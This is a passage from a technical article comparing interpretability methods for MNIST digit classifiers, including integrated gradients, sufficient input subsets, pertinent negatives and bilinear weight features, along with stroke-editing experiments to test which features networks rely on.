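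Even so, the first row is weak evidence, because erasing both left strokes turns an 8 into a 3, and any accurate network must then classify the image as "3", whichever features it uses. Smaller edits are more informative. If erasing only the upper left stroke lowers $D$ by 7 and erasing only the lower left stroke lowers it by 1, this network relies mostly on the upper stroke, which we couldn't learn from its accuracy alone. The two separate drops add up to 8, less than the joint drop of 10.5, so the strokes are also partly redundant.

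### Erasing one digit to make another

The digit-conversion test in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* carries out the middle part of this procedure. It erases only pixels that favour the original class over the target and measures the change in log-odds between the two classes, which for 8 and 3 is the change in $D$. The main results use 1,000 test images for each conversion.

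The paper also recommends subtracting the average of all ten classes' maps from each class's map, because adding the same number to every score does not change the softmax. This correction cancels when one class's map is subtracted from another's, so it does not change a map of $D$.

The test was designed to rank attribution methods, and it gives weaker evidence about which strokes classifiers use. It can erase about as many pixels as there are inked pixels in a typical digit, so a large change in the log-odds doesn't show that erasing one small stroke would have been enough to cause it. The main comparison is between methods and doesn't include erasing an equal amount of other ink. The test also only erases ink, so it can turn an 8 into a 3 or a 6 but can't turn a 3 into an 8.

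For a linear score, gradient times input would identify the best pixels to erase, because the pixels' contributions don't interact. Guided backpropagation did poorly at separating classes. The paper suggests this is because it discards negative gradients, which carry the evidence against a class.

### A map of the whole dataset

Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, combine the maps of many images into one map for each digit. The value of pixel $j$ is

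$$h_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[R_j\,(y - \bar{y})\right]}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_y}$$

where $R_j$ is the pixel's integrated gradients attribution on one image for the probability of the digit, and $y$ is 1 if the image shows that digit and 0 otherwise. The share of images showing the digit is $\bar{y}$, and $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the probability and of $y$. The values of all the pixels add up to the correlation between the network's probability and the true labels.

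A nearly perfect classifier's probabilities are almost the same as the labels, so $\sigma_f \approx \sigma_y$, and $h_j$ is approximately the pixel's average attribution on images of the digit minus its average on all other images. For example, when the digit is zero, a pixel that averages 0.02 on zeros and −0.01 on other digits has $h_j \approx 0.03$.

Lelièvre and Chen applied this to an MNIST network with two convolutional layers, five dense layers and over 99% accuracy. They averaged over 32 baselines drawn from the dataset, with 32 steps for each. High values mostly followed the outline of the average digit, but some lay where the digit has no ink, such as the centre of the 0 and the inside of the angle of the 7. Maps of single 4s often had strong positive attribution between the two upper branches, but at a different place in each image.

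These results support the claim that the network responds to gaps as well as ink. A black baseline would have hidden the response to gaps. But a high value in the centre of the 0 could arise either because the empty centre raises the probability of "0" on zeros or because ink there lowers it on other digits. Reporting the two averages separately would distinguish between these explanations.

The maps also compare each digit with all nine others, so they can't show what separates an 8 from a 3. To find that, one could use only the images of 3s and 8s and replace the probability with $D$.

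Lelièvre and Chen also outlined the pixels most likely to differ from those of other digits. Many high values fell inside these outlines, but some did not. Lelièvre and Chen conclude from this that the network combines pixels conditionally rather than solving the task naively. That conclusion is too strong, because a plain weighted sum of pixels can also give weight to suppressors, which are uninformative on their own. The mismatch shows that the network doesn't weight pixels only by how informative each one is on its own, but it doesn't show that the network detects combinations of them.

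### The fewest pixels that keep the answer

A sufficient input subset is a smallest set of pixels that keeps the network confident when every other pixel is replaced by its average value. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, require the probability of the class to stay at 0.7 or above. Their search has three stages:

1. Mask the pixel whose removal lowers the probability least, and repeat until every pixel is masked.
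2. Restore pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the probability reaches 0.7. The restored pixels are the first subset.
3. Mask that subset in the original image and search the remaining pixels for another. Stop when they can no longer reach 0.7.

For a 28 by 28 image, the first stage runs the network $784 + 783 + \dots + 1 = 307{,}720$ times, though many of these runs can happen in parallel.

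Unlike integrated gradients and Shapley values, the subsets distinguish the two functions. When removed strokes are replaced with black, $\min(1, a+b)$ has two subsets, $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$, because either stroke is enough, while $\max(0, a+b-1)$ has only $\{a, b\}$ because both strokes are necessary. So if an attribution map puts equal weight on the two loops of an 8, the subsets can show whether the network needs both.

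Carter and colleagues searched for subsets of pixels in all the MNIST test images that a convolutional network with 99.1% accuracy classified with enough confidence. They grouped the subsets for each digit by the positions of their pixels. The subsets for "4" formed eight groups. One group consisted of parallel slanted lines, which they say never occur in other digits.

They also altered a 9 slightly so that the network confidently classified it as a 4. The change is hard to see in the altered image, but the image's subsets resembled those of ordinary 4s.

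The method shows which pixels are enough for the network to classify a digit, which may differ from what it relies on when the whole digit is visible. In one example, the probability of "9" fell below 0.7 as pixels were removed, then rose above it again when fewer were left, so the final subset was smaller than it would have been if the search had stopped at the first fall. The network's confidence on such sparse images may have little to do with how it classifies ordinary digits. One can test a subset by erasing it from the intact digit and comparing the drop in probability with the drop from erasing other ink.

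### Strokes that must be absent

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, look for the least ink that would change the network's answer if someone added it. They call this a pertinent negative. For an image $x$ of a 3, the search looks for added ink $\delta$ that minimises

$$c \cdot \max\Big(S_3(x+\delta) - \max_{k \neq 3} S_k(x+\delta),\ -\kappa\Big) + \beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\lVert x+\delta - \mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

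The first term rewards added ink that makes the classifier choose another class, and $\kappa$ sets the margin at which the reward stops growing. The next two terms keep the addition small and confined to a few pixels. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a second network trained to compress and reconstruct digits. It reconstructs unusual images badly, so this term penalises additions that don't look like part of a digit. The constants $c$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the terms' relative weights.

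On a convolutional network with 99.4% accuracy, adding a short horizontal line at the top of a 3 changed the network's answer to 5, and adding a horizontal line to a 4 changed it to 9. These are direct findings about the network because they come from changing the input and observing a different answer. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that a pertinent negative is a counterfactual explanation, meaning a small change to the input that leads to a different output.

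Dhurandhar and colleagues report that the additions changed the class in 100% of cases. The search accepts only additions that change the class, so this figure shows that the search succeeded. It doesn't show that the search found the strokes the network normally checks for, since many other additions might also have changed the class.

The autoencoder is partly responsible for how natural the strokes look. Dhurandhar and colleagues also searched for pertinent positives, small amounts of existing ink that are enough to keep the class. For one 2, a small part of the tail was enough without the autoencoder, but with it the result had a thicker tail and more of the curve. The network and the image were the same, so the extra ink reflects the autoencoder's model of a plausible digit. The thicker line that turns a 4 into a 9 with the autoencoder should be interpreted with the same caution.

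A fair control for the 3 is to draw the same short line elsewhere, for example at the bottom or beside the digit. If $S_5 - S_3$ rises by 8 when the line is at the top and by at most 2 when it is in the other places, the line's position matters.

Fel and colleagues make maps for a rival class without choosing a baseline. They let every pixel change by up to 0.5 and compute an upper limit on how far the score for "9" could exceed the score for "4". They then forbid changes in one region and measure its importance by how much the limit falls. Doing this separately for brightening and darkening shows where adding ink would favour a 9 and where removing it would. However, the permitted changes include faint patterns across the whole image that nobody would recognise as strokes, so the map may show where the network is easy to fool rather than what it uses on ordinary handwriting.

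### Features read from the weights

In some networks one can read stroke patterns from the weights without choosing any image. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained digit classifiers with a bilinear layer, which multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs instead of using ReLUs. Without biases, every class score is a sum of squares:

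$$S = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(v_k \cdot x)^2$$

Each $v_k$ has one number per pixel, so one can display it as an image with positive and negative regions. The size of $\lambda_k$ gives the feature's strength, and its sign determines whether a match raises or lowers the score. Because the match is squared, ink in either the positive or the negative region produces a strong response, while equal matches with both cancel.

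Only a few features per digit had much influence. For "5", the two strongest positive features respond to the horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. The negative features respond to signs of other digits, such as an upward curve at the top right. The strongest negative feature for "4" responds to a stroke that would turn it into a 9, which matches the pertinent negative that Dhurandhar and colleagues found in a different kind of network.

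Negative features can determine which digit a classifier chooses. For one badly drawn 5, the positive features supported "5", "6" and "8" about equally, and the classifier chose "5" because the negative features for "5" responded least. A map of the "5" score alone would not show that the negative features for "6" and "8" responded more strongly.

Pearce and colleagues don't compare their features with attribution maps, but the relationship follows from the formula. On the path from a black image, the gradient grows in proportion to the brightness, so integrated gradients gives

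$$R_i = x_i \sum_k \lambda_k\,(v_k \cdot x)\,v_{k,i}$$

where $v_{k,i}$ is feature $k$'s value at pixel $i$. The map is therefore a blend of the features, each weighted by how strongly it responds to the image, and then multiplied by the ink. Gradient times input gives exactly twice these values. Attribution maps of these networks must agree with the weights wherever the digit has ink, and they are blank everywhere else.

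An attribution map can leave a stroke blank even when the score depends on it. Suppose a score is $(a - b)^2$, where $a$ is a stroke leaning left and $b$ a stroke leaning right. If only $a$ is present, integrated gradients assigns 1 to $a$ and 0 to $b$. The map doesn't show that $b$ alone would have given the same score, or that adding $b$ to $a$ would reduce the score to zero. Real features can behave like this. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, found a feature for "1" whose positive and negative regions match 1s at different slants.

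Attribution maps can also miss a fault that is visible in the weights. Networks trained without added noise had large weights on pixels near the image border, which almost never contain ink. Pearce and colleagues drew a pattern using only border pixels that were active in fewer than 1% of images, and it pushed the network towards the wrong digit more effectively than random patterns did. On an ordinary digit, a map with a black baseline assigns those pixels zero attribution.

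This method requires a suitable architecture. It did not work on the original network from the hidden-rule challenge, but a bilinear network trained on the same task had one dominant feature that resembled the hint digit.

### Where the pixels are and what they form

An attribution map shows where the important pixels are, but not what the network detects there. Suppose twelve pixels form a ring, and consider two scores:

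$$S_A = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12} x_i, \qquad S_B = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{12} x_i - 11\Big)$$

$S_A$ measures the amount of ink, while $S_B$ is zero unless the ring is almost complete. On a complete white ring, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives every pixel an attribution of $\tfrac{1}{12}$ for both scores, so the maps are identical. Blackening one pixel lowers $S_A$ to $\tfrac{11}{12}$ and $S_B$ to 0.

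Even $S_B$ doesn't detect loops in general, because it ignores a ring in any other position. When a map highlights the upper left stroke of an 8, the network may be responding to ink at those pixels, to an upright edge somewhere on the left, or to a closed loop. Each possibility predicts a different pattern of changes in $D$:

| Edit to the 8 | Ink at these pixels | An upright edge on the left | A closed loop |
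|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the upper left stroke | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Cut the upper loop open on the right | No change | No change | Falls |
| Move the whole digit right by one stroke's width | Falls | No change | No change |
| Redraw the left stroke as a sideways V through new pixels, keeping the loop closed | Falls | Falls | No change |

The first edit doesn't distinguish the three hypotheses. Thickening the left stroke by one pixel on its outer side is also useful, because none of the three predicts that this will change $D$. If $D$ rises anyway, the network is probably measuring the amount of ink on the left.

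Each edit needs its own control. For example, a narrow cut through a loop removes perhaps three to six pixels of ink, so the control should remove the same number from the outside of the stroke, leaving the loop closed. If $D$ falls by 2 for the cut and by 0.3 for the control, the loss of ink isn't the main cause of the larger drop.

But the cut also creates two stroke ends, and a 3 has stroke ends where an 8 has none. Drawing a short spur on the outside of the loop can separate the two explanations, because it adds an end without opening the loop. If the spur lowers $D$ about as much as the cut does, the network is more likely responding to ends than to loops.

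Real networks will rarely match one column exactly. A convolutional network with pooling tolerates small shifts even if it is sensitive to position over longer distances, so it is better to plot $D$ for shifts of one, two, three and more pixels. If the network wasn't trained on shifted digits, $D$ may fall simply because the image is unfamiliar. It helps to compare this fall with the fall for 3s shifted by the same amount, because a general loss of confidence would shrink the score difference for both digits.

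When Pearce and colleagues trained bilinear networks on digits shifted by up to 7 pixels in each direction, the networks learned several copies of the same stroke detector at different locations instead of one that works anywhere. These networks use dense layers, which have no built-in way to share a detector between positions, so the result may not extend to convolutional networks.

### Differences between networks and training runs

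Carter and colleagues compared their convolutional network with a dense one with 98.3% accuracy. When they pooled both networks' sufficient subsets for "4" and grouped them again, most groups contained subsets from only one network. The convolutional network's subsets were mainly short, connected strokes covering a small part of the digit, while the dense network's were spread over the whole figure. Subsets sufficient for one network were usually not sufficient for the other.

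They infer that the convolutional network would more easily mistake other written characters for a 4 if those characters shared a stroke with it. Drawing such characters and running both networks on them would test this directly.

Lelièvre and Chen found much less difference. The overall patterns in their networks' dataset maps were the same. The dense network, with accuracy above 97%, had slightly sharper local changes than the convolutional one, and a convolutional network with ReLUs had faint checkerboard patterns.

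The two results are compatible because the methods keep different information. A dataset map averages over thousands of images, and for any accurate classifier its values must add up to nearly 1. Two networks could rely on different strokes in each image and still have similar averages. Sufficient subsets describe single images, but the search for them may also pick up quirks in how each network handles mostly masked digits. Testing both networks on the same images, with the same strokes erased and the rest left intact, would avoid both problems.

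Features seem to vary less between training runs than between architectures, at least for bilinear networks. Pearce and colleagues trained five networks of each size and found that the strongest feature for each digit had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs. This agreement is more convincing than it would be for all-positive maps because the features have both positive and negative regions. In the earlier experiments with bilinear networks, the best-matching features of a much smaller network had similarities of only 0.5 to 0.6, although some still looked alike.

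Training choices can affect the features a network learns more than its random starting weights do. Adding noise to the training images removed most of the weight on border pixels and made the features look more like digits. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had little effect. Two networks with the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy can therefore depend on different pixels.

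This variation is easy to measure for a small digit network by training ten copies from different random starts and repeating the stroke edits on each. If erasing the upper left stroke lowers $D$ by 6 to 8 points in all ten, the claim can cover networks trained this way, but if the drop ranges from 1 to 12 points, the claim holds only for the particular network tested.
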